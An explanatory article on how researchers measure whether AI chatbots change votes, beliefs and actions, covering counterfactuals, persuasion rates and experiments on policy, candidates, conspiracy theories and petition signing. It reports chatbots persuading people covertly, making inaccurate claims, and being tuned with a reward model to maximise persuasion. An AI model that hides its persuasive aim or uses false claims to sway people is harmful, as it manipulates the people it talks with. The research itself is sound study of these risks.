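# How to measure whether AI persuasion changes votes, purchases and beliefs across a population

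## What does it mean to say that AI persuasion changed votes, sales or beliefs?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do. It includes chatbots that argue with a user about a policy, advertisements and social media posts written by a language model, and shopping assistants that steer a customer toward a product. Economists and political scientists have long studied persuasion. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of research on advertising, campaigning, fundraising and financial advice, broadly defines a persuasive message as one from a sender who has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behavior. Software can now hold persuasive conversations with any number of people at once, for a few cents each.

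Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot and then ask about their views. The effects are often large, but they can differ greatly from those of ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both in one sample of American voters. One openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, raised support for the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points. Other participants spent eight weeks with an assistant that slipped arguments about the same policy into everyday chats. Their support moved by about 1 point, a change small enough to be due to chance. Both are valid measures of AI persuasion, so judging which applies to a real electorate requires knowing exactly who received what, and what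 it was compared with.

### One voter and an electorate

Suppose Anna talks with a chatbot that favors a ballot measure and then votes yes. Whether the chatbot changed her vote depends on what she would have done without it, which is called the counterfactual. If she would have voted yes anyway, the effect on her vote is zero, however convincing she found the conversation. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) describes two potential outcomes for each person, one with the message and one without, and notes that a researcher can observe only one of them. More data about Anna does not reveal the other. Even her opinion from the week before is an imperfect stand-in, because the news, her friends and a rival campaign could also have changed her mind that week.

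For an electorate, the effect is the change in the overall vote. If 52 percent vote yes with the chatbot and 50 percent would have done so without it, the effect is 2 percentage points. This is a net figure, so the chatbot may have won over 2 voters in every hundred and repelled none, or won over 10 and repelled 8.

Researchers still need to estimate what would have happened without the chatbot. Comparing people who used it with people who did not is a poor way to do this, because the two groups differed to begin with. Jun and Lee give the example of Fox News, where whether someone watches may depend on how that person already votes. Randomization deals with this problem by assigning people to the persuasive chatbot or a comparison group by chance, so that age, party, temper and every unmeasured trait do not affect who gets the chatbot. In large groups these traits balance out, apart from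 small chance differences whose likely size can be estimated statistically. Researchers can then use the comparison group's answers to estimate how the chatbot group would have answered without the chatbot.

### Compared with what?

"Without the chatbot" can still mean several things. Anna might have heard no argument, received a call from a human canvasser, or used a neutral chatbot.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made several of these comparisons. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group, 8.2 points compared with ordinary people recruited online, and 4.6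 points compared with elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. All three figures are based on the same AI conversations. The 13-point figure applies to a campaign that uses AI to talk to people it would otherwise have left alone, and the 4.6-point figure to one that replaces world-class debaters with AI.

The choice of comparison can decide whether there is an effect to report. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case moved it by 0.349 points, and the researchers could not distinguish the two effects. The chatbot was clearly persuasive, but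 the study found no evidence that it would help a campaign more than a good video would.

Such answers also go out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the tuition question again with newer models, which raised support by 20.3 percentage points over the placebo, compared with 13.5 for a human video. The video was shorter this time, at 30 to 60 seconds, but that alone does not explain the gap, because the 2025 study also tested advertisements of that length and found no advantage for the chatbot. The newer chatbots wrote more than twice as much per conversation, which may explain part of the gain.

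A study can also compare two chatbots that argue for opposite sides. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) assigned participants to a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris or one that favored Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. Stated votes for Harris were 3.1 percentage points higher in the pro-Harris group than in the pro-Trump group. The pro-Harris chatbot raised stated votes for her by only 2.1 points compared with participants' own answers before the conversation. The 3.1-point difference is useful to a company deciding which candidate its chatbot should favor, but it overstates the effect of a campaign adding one chatbot to an election that had none.

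In the eight-week study, Velez and colleagues gave the comparison group the same assistant without the hidden instruction. The 1-point difference they found is therefore the effect of the instruction, and the study doesn't show whether using a chatbot for eight weeks changes political views in some other way. The effect on sales also depends on the comparison. A shopper who buys shoes on an assistant's advice might otherwise have bought them through a search advertisement, bought a rival's pair, or kept the money, and the brand, the shop and an economist would each count that sale differently.

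### Assigned and reached

Persuaders rarely reach everyone they target. Suppose a campaign randomly divides 200 voters into two groups of 100. It invites one group to talk with a chatbot, and 50 of them do. The other group has no access to the chatbot. On election day, 43 people in the invited group and 40 in the other group vote yes.

The average treatment effect is the mean difference in an outcome between being assigned a treatment and being assigned the comparison. When some people never receive what they were assigned, researchers usually call this difference the intent-to-treat effect, because it counts everyone they meant to treat. Here it is 3 percentage points.

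The complier effect is the effect on people who receive the treatment because of their assignment. If the invitation changed votes only through the conversation, the 3 extra votes must have come from the 50 people who talked with the chatbot, which gives an effect of 3/50, or 6 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that the invitation drove nobody away from a chatbot they would otherwise have used. This estimate applies only to the people who accepted the invitation. The 50 who ignored it may be harder to persuade, so a campaign that reached them too should not expect another 3 votes.

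In a survey experiment, almost everyone assigned a conversation has it, so the intent-to-treat effect and the complier effect are nearly the same. In other settings the gap is often larger, because many people never receive the message they were assigned. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment on more than a million and a half Yahoo users in which only 64 percent of those assigned to see a retailer's advertisements saw them.

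In the eight-week study, the intent-to-treat effect was 0.034 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and dividing by it lets researchers compare results from different scales.) Assignment made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its side. Velez and colleagues divide the effect by that increase and get a complier effect of 0.068. The single open conversation had an effect of 0.36. Low exposure therefore accounts for only part of the difference, since people whom the hidden arguments did reach moved about a fifth as far.

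### Four points are not four percent

Lin and colleagues also asked participants to place themselves on a scale from 0, for Harris, to 100, for Trump. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Each point is a unit of attitude, so someone who goes from 96 to 92 has moved four points and still votes for Trump. The result does not mean that nearly 4 percent of Trump's voters changed sides, though loose wording can make it sound that way. Scientific American quoted a description of the experiment's shift as "a couple of percentage points", but a percentage point is one person in every hundred.

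The number of votes changed by a given shift in average support depends on how many people are near the cutoff for voting yes and on whose support shifts. Each row below describes an invented group of 100 voters whose average support for a ballot measure rises by 4 scale points. Voters who score above 50 vote yes.

| Starting positions | What happens | Voters who cross 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 voters at 10, 50 at 90 | Everyone gains 4 points | 0 |
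| 35 voters at 10, 30 at 48, 35 at 90 | Everyone gains 4 points | 30 |
| 50 voters at 20, 50 at 90 | Ten of the voters at 20 gain 40 points each | 10 |

A referee for Lin and colleagues' article raised this point in the published review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), worrying about people who only go from 100 to 98 and asking for an analysis of those who crossed 50. Another referee doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points on such a scale matters in the real world. Asking people how they would vote is more informative because the result is a share of people, though it still reflects only what they say they would do. When Lin and colleagues asked Canadians how they would vote if the election were that day, the pro-Carney chatbot raised the share choosing Mark Carney by 8.4 percentage points, and the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised the share choosing Pierre Poilievre by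 9.8 points, each compared with the chatbot for the other side.

Labels in the research literature can be misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues report their results in "percentage points", but they measured average agreement on a 0 to 100 scale, so the 13 points above are scale points. They separately report how many people changed sides. Of the participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the different groups of human persuaders.

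There is also no fixed rate for converting points on an opinion scale into percentage points of support. In the basic income study, a shift of 0.49 points on a five-point scale corresponded to a shift of 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. In the first tuition study, 0.36 points corresponded to about 13 percentage points. Part of the difference comes from where researchers draw the line between support and lack of support. Both teams counted a neutral answer as a lack of support, so they counted a move from neutral to mild agreement as a conversion, but not a move from strong to mild opposition.

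### The persuasion rate

A small change in votes can come from a weak message that many people heard, or from a strong one that hardly anyone did. It can also come from a strong message to an audience that mostly agreed already. Economists who study the media use the persuasion rate to tell these cases apart. It is the share of people converted by a message, among those whom the message reached and who were not already convinced:

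**persuasion rate = difference in outcome ÷ (difference in exposure × share not already convinced)**

In the example of the 200 voters, the difference in outcome is 3 percentage points, the difference in exposure is 50 points, and 60 percent would not have voted yes without exposure. The persuasion rate is therefore 0.03 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6), or 10 percent. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, mailers raise turnout by only 1 percentage point, but the persuasion rate is 50 percent because only 10 percent of the target group received one and 80 percent would have voted regardless.

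Effects that look very different in percentage points can be closer when expressed as persuasion rates. American towns where the cable company had added Fox News gave Republicans about half a percentage point more of the 2000 presidential vote. Access to an independent television channel in Russia moved votes by 2.2 points, and free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* moved them by 11.2. DellaVigna and Gentzkow adjusted for exposure and for people who were already convinced, and calculated persuasion rates of 11.6, 10.2 and 20 percent, respectively.

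Jun and Lee showed that the common formula can give the wrong rate. The difference in outcome comes from the people the message reached, but the share not already convinced comes from the whole population, and that share may be different among the people reached. In the mailer example, suppose that ten people in a group of 100 received a mailer and one extra person voted. If the recipients were typical, two of the ten would have stayed at home without the mailer, and it persuaded one of them. If the mailers went mainly to people who seldom vote, perhaps six of the ten would have stayed at home, and the true rate would be one in six. The formula gives 50 percent in both cases. It can even give a rate above 100 percent. It often overstates the true rate, according to the abstract of the published version of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*.

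When nobody knows who was exposed, Jun and Lee calculate a lower bound by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the share of people not already convinced. For the 200 voters, this gives 3 ÷ 60, or at least 5 percent. This method is useful for AI because outsiders can seldom see who discussed what with a chatbot, but it assumes that the message pushed nobody the other way.

*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) distinguishes the persuasion rate just described, which it calls the forward rate, from the backward rate, which is the share of exposed people giving the desired response who did so because of the message. If the 50 voters who talked with the chatbot were typical, 20 of them would have voted yes without it, and 23 actually did. The forward rate is therefore 3 in 30, and the backward rate is 3 in 23. The backward rate is the better measure of how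 many of a campaign's supporters voted yes because of its chatbot.

### From a conversation to a population

A persuasion rate describes how well a message works on the people it reaches. An electorate or a market also contains everyone it misses, and time passes before anyone votes or buys. Chen and colleagues build their 2025 framework on an old distinction from political science: a person has to receive a message before he or she can accept it. Adding what happens afterward gives a formula for the whole population:

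**population shift = share exposed × effect on those exposed × share persisting × share carried into action − opposing persuasion**

Here is the formula with invented numbers. In an electorate of one million, 10 percent of voters have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, which raises support among them by 10 percentage points. By election day 30 percent of that gain remains, and half of what remains turns into votes. The shift is 0.10 × 10 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.15 percentage points, which is 1,500 votes. A rival campaign with an equally good chatbot reaches 4 percent of voters and takes back 600. The net gain is 900 votes, even though a survey experiment that measured support right after the conversation would show a 10-point effect.

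The share carried into action does not apply to beliefs. For sales, the effect is a change in the share of people who intend to buy, and the opposing persuasion is competitors' marketing.

Because the terms multiply, changing any of them by the same proportion has the same effect, but in practice some vary more than others. According to the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. In the invented election, making the chatbot 50 percent more persuasive raises the shift before opposition from 0.15 to about 0.23 points. Showing the original chatbot to 60 percent of voters raises it to 0.9 points.

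The formula is easy to misuse. It gives an answer in votes only if the effect is in percentage points. The effect also has to be the effect on people who were exposed, because an intent-to-treat effect already includes people who were not, and multiplying it by the share exposed would adjust for them twice. A harder problem is that the formula's terms may be measured on different people. Velez and colleagues suspect that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are the most politically engaged, whose opinions are the hardest to change. If so, an effect measured on paid participants overstates the effect on people who would start such conversations themselves. Voters also talk to each other, so one person's exposure can change another person's vote, which is known as interference.

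The main research methods supply different parts of the calculation. Survey experiments measure the effect on people who are exposed and, if researchers question them again later, how much of that effect persists. Field experiments test persuasion where people ordinarily encounter it, so they measure exposure and effect together. Natural experiments use a change that no researcher assigned, such as the arrival of Fox News on some towns' cable systems, to estimate the total shift, including the effect of the opposition's efforts. Simulations and calculations combine estimates from other studies and test how much the answer depends on each one.

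## What do paid survey experiments measure, and how large are the effects they find?

Most survey experiments on AI persuasion follow similar steps. Hackenburg and colleagues' study, which set AI against champion debaters, is a good example because the researchers also recontacted participants months later.

### One experiment, step by step

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and paid them about £12 an hour. Each participant first read one of ten positions on British policy and answered three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers used the average as the participant's starting attitude. A web application then randomly assigned the participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or the control group.

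Participants chatted with an AI by text and could stop after anywhere from two to ten exchanges. The typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade people mainly by giving them information, and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The control group had a neutral chat with ChatGPT instead. Afterward, everyone answered the same three questions again.

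Suppose average agreement rises from 45 to 60 in the AI group and from 45 to 47 in the control group. The control group heard no argument, so its 2-point rise must come from something else, such as second thoughts when people saw the questions again. Subtracting those 2 points from the AI group's 15-point rise gives an estimated AI effect of 13 scale points. In practice, the researchers used a statistical model that compares the final answers of people who discussed the same issue and started with the same attitude.

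Adjusting for the first set of answers makes the estimate much more precise. People differ widely in their opinions, and most of the variation in their second answers was already present in their first. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64 percent of the variance in the second, which improves precision almost as much as tripling the number of participants.

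Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if the people who finish are alike in every group. In the first of the four studies, 5 percent of participants dropped out after meeting their partner, and the groups with human persuaders lost more people than the AI group did. If the participants who quit were those who disliked a debater's arguments, the debaters would seem more persuasive than they were. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the gap between AI and humans under the least favorable assumptions about who had left, and AI was still more persuasive.

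### Policies, candidates and conspiracy theories

The largest set of these experiments appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments, with a combined sample of 76,977, in which British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models. Across all conditions, a conversation moved agreement by an average of 9.4 scale points (which they, too, call percentage points). People who disagreed beforehand moved by 15.2.

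The researchers also estimated how large an effect a persuader could achieve by combining the best model, instructions, training and personal data. They picked the best combinations using one part of the data and measured their effect in another, so that a lucky result could not inflate the estimate. The estimated effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed.

Opinions of well-known politicians appear harder to move. Lin and colleagues ran their experiments during real campaigns, with more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 scale points, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by only about 1.5. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters who favored the other side by about 10 points. One plausible reason for the difference is that Americans had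 already heard almost everything about Trump. In research on human persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, information moved voters more when it concerned candidates they knew less about. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, a subject on which few people had heard years of campaign messages.

Chatbots can also change beliefs about facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own reasons for believing. Belief fell by about 20 percent, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested the same approach on 789 Americans within days of the July 2024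 attempt on Donald Trump's life. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracies about the shooting by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with discussing something irrelevant with a chatbot or reading a fact sheet.

The AI Trials Observatory, a review that Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg published in November 2026 and plan to keep updating, collects randomized trials of how AI affects the accuracy of beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite its finding that conspiracy belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. Their own open conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. On a scale of 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25 points, those effects would be about 11 and 9 points, so conspiracy beliefs seem no harder to change than opinions on policy. The evidence supported the chatbots' side in these trials, but chatbots may be able to persuade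 people without that support. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which language models talked people into believing conspiracy theories.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its instructions to estimate how much each change added to the persuasive effect. The table gives the main results in scale points.

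| Change | Effect before the change | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing in the main training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
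| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (companies' models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text. OpenAI did not disclose what it changed. The researchers also did their own post-training. They first trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, but this made no detectable difference. They then used 56,283 other conversations to train a separate reward model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

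With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, even if large companies put safeguards on theirs. The method improved the companies' models less, possibly because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to matter.

No form of personalization added more than 1 point, which is surprisingly little given how much people worry about political microtargeting. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting attitude and reasons for it, and in some versions nine more facts, such as age, gender and party.

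They also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which canvassers draw out the other person's own experiences, both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62 percent were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because explicitly telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 707-issue study, and 95.7 percent of its claims passed the accuracy threshold.

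Lin and colleagues also concluded that facts matter, partly because their chatbot was less persuasive when they forbade it to use them. This agreement is weaker support than it would be from independent teams, because the two papers share some authors, as Stafford (2025) points out in *Language models are persuasive*. A separate team, Chen and colleagues, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants in total and found no overall advantage from telling a model to use information. The instruction helped Claude and Grok a little but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points, so a campaign would have to test its instructions on the model it planned to use. Chen and colleagues also suggest that a ban on facts may make a chatbot worse at conversation in general, which would itself reduce its effect.

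### Against people and advertisements

Until recently, researchers disagreed about whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) still described the findings as inconsistent. One problem was that the human persuaders were often other survey participants with no training and little reason to try hard.

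Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with skilled, motivated human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and hired the best 87. The 56 elite debaters chose the issues themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. Both groups earned a bonus for each conversation based on their performance relative to the AI, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI beat the tournament winners by 5.6 scale points, slightly more than its lead over the debaters. In a later study, it beat 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, by 5.9 points.

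Before a rematch, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. In the rematch, they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their average effect rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance, and was still 4.1 points below the AI's. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader across the first two studies. The most persuasive, a coached debater, had an effect 4 points below the AI's average.

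The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held some of its replies to lengths and delays similar to the debaters' own. The AI normally answered in less than a second with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. With the restriction, the estimated difference was 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The restriction changed length, speed and the number of facts together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Either way, a campaign's AI that has to send short text messages may do no better than a good human volunteer.

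The contest was also entirely in writing. Canvassers normally talk to people at the door, and nobody has run the same comparison there. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the result may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a family doctor.

Campaigns spend much of their money on advertising, so advertisements are another useful comparison. Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with advertisements that other researchers had tested on other people, in other elections. Chen and colleagues criticize that approach and randomly assigned people to a chatbot or an advertisement within one experiment. In the tuition test described earlier, the chatbots moved opinion more than the human video did. They planned the same test for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. They took the advertisement's effect from their 2025 study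 instead, giving more weight to earlier participants who resembled the new ones. By this estimate, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 percentage points and the advertisement by 5.9. The tuition result is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on matching two samples.

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues had newer models argue against each participant's own view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed support by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. All four did better when they argued for the policy, which was the liberal position on both issues. Claude changed support by 26.2 points when it argued for the policy and 11.8 when it argued against it. The models may have argued the liberal side better, or the conservatives in the sample may have been easier to persuade. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because each chatbot talked only to people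 who disagreed with the side it argued.

### How long the effects last

The effect of persuasion on an election depends on how much of it lasts until polling day. Velez and colleagues tested this on a small scale in their eight-week study, paying people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced account. The chatbot that praised it moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.101, or 60 percent of the original. In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

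The debater study has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants answered the same questions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points right after the conversation to 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. About a third of the original participants did not return, but those who had talked with AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with a person.

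These results come from different topics, models and people, so they don't form a single curve of how effects fade over time. But they suggest that timing matters a great deal. If 40 percent of an effect remains after a month and 14 percent after most of a year, a conversation in October has almost three times as much effect on election day as one held the previous winter.

Effects on conspiracy beliefs may last longer than effects on political views. Costello and colleagues found that the effect on conspiracy beliefs had not shrunk after two months. One possible reason is that people who stop believing the moon landing was faked seldom meet anyone who tries to change their minds back, while people keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

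### Do participants say what researchers want to hear?

Participants in these studies answer some questions, spend a quarter of an hour hearing one side of the argument, and then answer the same questions again. They can easily guess what result the researchers want, and moving a slider ten points to provide it takes little effort. Psychologists call a change made for this reason a demand effect. Participants do notice the attempt to persuade them. In the eight-week study by Velez and colleagues, people who had the open conversation about basic income rated the chatbot's intent to persuade 1.55 standard deviations higher than people who had chatted about autumn.

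The neutral control group solves only part of this problem. It removes any change that comes from answering twice or enjoying a chat. But people in the control group have heard no argument, so they don't know which answer would please anyone. If people in the persuasion group shift their answers a few points toward the argument out of politeness, the estimate still includes those points. Asking for attitudes beforehand doesn't remove them either, and it may make the study's purpose more obvious.

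Comparisons between persuaders are better evidence. Participants who talked with the fast AI, the slowed AI or a debater all heard arguments for the same position and did not know which kind of partner they had, so politeness should have raised all their answers by roughly the same amount. But the fast AI moved people 4.2 points further than the slowed one. Politeness might explain part of that gap, since a longer and more forceful case could make the desired answer clearer, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

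Researchers can also tell participants the chatbot's purpose. Orchinik and Rand, in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), warned some participants before they talked with a persuasive chatbot. Across two studies, with final samples of 1,992 and 1,216 people, the warnings reduced persuasion by about 46 percent. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent weakened its effect. If participants mainly wanted to go along with the chatbot, a warning should have made that easier. But a warning can create its own demand effect, because it hints that the researchers want people to resist.

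Hackenburg and colleagues rely mostly on persistence to distinguish real changes of mind from polite answers. Someone who gave a polite answer in the winter has little reason to repeat it the following September, when no chatbot has just made the case. The 1.9 points that remained are therefore probably a real change of mind. The follow-up is much weaker evidence about the 11 points that disappeared. Participants may have believed the argument and later forgotten it, heard better arguments from the other side, or never really agreed. Donations of real money, covered in the next section, are a further check because they cost the participant something.

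Demand effects probably inflate the immediate results, but no study has measured by how much. They can't easily explain the differences between persuaders or effects that last for months.

### What random assignment secures and what it leaves out

Random assignment lets researchers estimate how a conversation affects the people who take part, but not how many people would have such a conversation if nobody paid them. Participants in the 707-issue study could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee. On average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as a sign that they were interested. But these people had signed up for a study, and the researchers had already given them the topic and the chatbot, so their staying doesn't show that they would open a chatbot at home and ask it about immigration policy.

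The size of the effect also depends on who takes part. In a separate test that Velez and colleagues ran on Prolific, one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. For the eight-week study, they recruited registered voters by e-mail in three states, and the open conversation on the same policy moved opinion by only 0.36, as given above. Each figure can be correct for its own sample, but random assignment doesn't show which is closer to the effect on a campaign's electorate.

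Participants in these experiments also usually hear from only one persuader, with no rival chatbot or friends in the conversation. Except in the donation study, the researchers record what participants say, not what they do.

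## Do people persuaded by AI go on to act?

Most experiments on AI persuasion record only what people say they think, while campaigns and charities want votes and donations. Opinion is only one influence on what people do. A voter can come to favor a ballot measure and still miss election day because of a late shift at work.

The table lists the outcomes researchers can measure, starting with the one furthest from a vote.

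| Outcome | How researchers observe it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | A rating on a scale | Whether the person will do anything about it |
| Stated intention | A question about future plans | Whether the person will follow through |
| Small real act | A signature or donation during the study | Whether the person would do something harder, later and unprompted |
| Recorded turnout | Official lists of who voted | Whom the person voted for |
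| Vote | Totals for an area, or voters' own reports | Which voters the message moved |

A gain on one measure does not guarantee a gain on the next. *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation* (Cao and Athey, 2024) reports a field experiment that showed American voters a message highlighting how both parties oversee the count. The experiment involved 14,000 voters before the 2022 midterm elections. The message raised trust in elections by 5 percentage points and lowered turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that reassured voters felt less need to take part.

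### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a chatbot could get people to act. They recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments and assigned each person one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of mother pigs. An AI model then tried to persuade the participant to sign, without revealing that aim, in a conversation that lasted about seven minutes on average. The control group talked with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

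Afterward, everyone could sign the petition. The researchers counted only people who went to the petition page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and pressed the button. The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the 2025 experiment and 19.7 points in the 2026 experiment. The later experiment used some newer models, several new sets of instructions and two new petitions, so the higher figure doesn't show that AI had become more persuasive in the six months between them.

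The 2025 participants could also donate part of their study bonus to the organization and raise more money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked with the persuasive AI donated about 8 pence more but made only 2.3 more clicks. Much of the increase in clicks came from one petition, on child poverty, and without that petition the result could be due to chance. Clicking was the dullest task and produced the weakest evidence of an effect, so the signing result may not hold for more demanding acts.

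The chatbots of 2026 led one in five participants to sign a petition they would not otherwise have signed, but raised support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations. That increase was less than half the effect of the open conversation about basic income that Velez and colleagues tested, so the chatbots would have looked weak if only attitudes had been measured.

Some of that effect may come from the request itself. The persuasive AI spent several minutes encouraging people to sign. People in the control group had also rated their support for the petition before their conversation, but nothing encouraged them to sign until the researchers offered them the chance at the end. Neither experiment included a written appeal or a human making the same request. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier petition experiments and found that the AI's effects were similar to, and in many cases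 larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. But the earlier experiments varied a great deal, so this comparison is much less reliable than a randomized one.

### Do the most convincing chatbots collect the most signatures?

Hackenburg and colleagues found little correlation between a chatbot's effect on people's attitudes and its effect on their actions. In 2025, they compared 15 versions of a chatbot, made from five models and three kinds of instructions, and estimated each version's effect on support for a petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 would be no linear relationship. In 2026, the correlation across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18. These results suggest that researchers can't test chatbots only on attitudes, which are easy to measure, and assume that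 the most persuasive one will also be best at getting people to act.

Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few versions. A standard calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the 2025 correlation, based on fifteen versions, and −0.60 to 0.79 for the 2026 correlation, based on eight. The 2025 result makes a very close relationship unlikely, but the 2026 result alone is compatible with a strong one. The estimates for individual versions are also imprecise. Each version in 2025 talked with a little over 400 people, so its estimated effect on signing could be wrong by several percentage points. Such errors tend to pull a correlation toward zero even when the true effects are strongly correlated.

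The correlation also compares chatbots with one another, so individual participants who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign than those who didn't. But the experiments give a campaign that wants signatures no good reason to choose its chatbot from an attitude survey.

Comparing the instructions directly gives clearer evidence. In 2025, telling the AI to use information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations and signing by 12 points. Other instructions raised support by only 0.07 standard deviations, but raised signing by 13 points. In 2026, the same approach was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signing, which it raised by 16.2 points. Letting the model choose freely among all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The differences in signing across the eight were larger than chance would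 usually produce.

Across the 15 versions, the average amount participants said they had learned had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on support and −0.15 with the effect on signing. The confidence intervals for these correlations do not overlap, even with so few versions. The 2026 figures were almost identical, at 0.85 and −0.16. Information therefore seems to affect attitudes more than signing, although the exact relationship between the two effects is still uncertain. This limits how far the findings of the 707-issue study apply, because the instructions that were most persuasive in that study were the least effective at getting people to sign.

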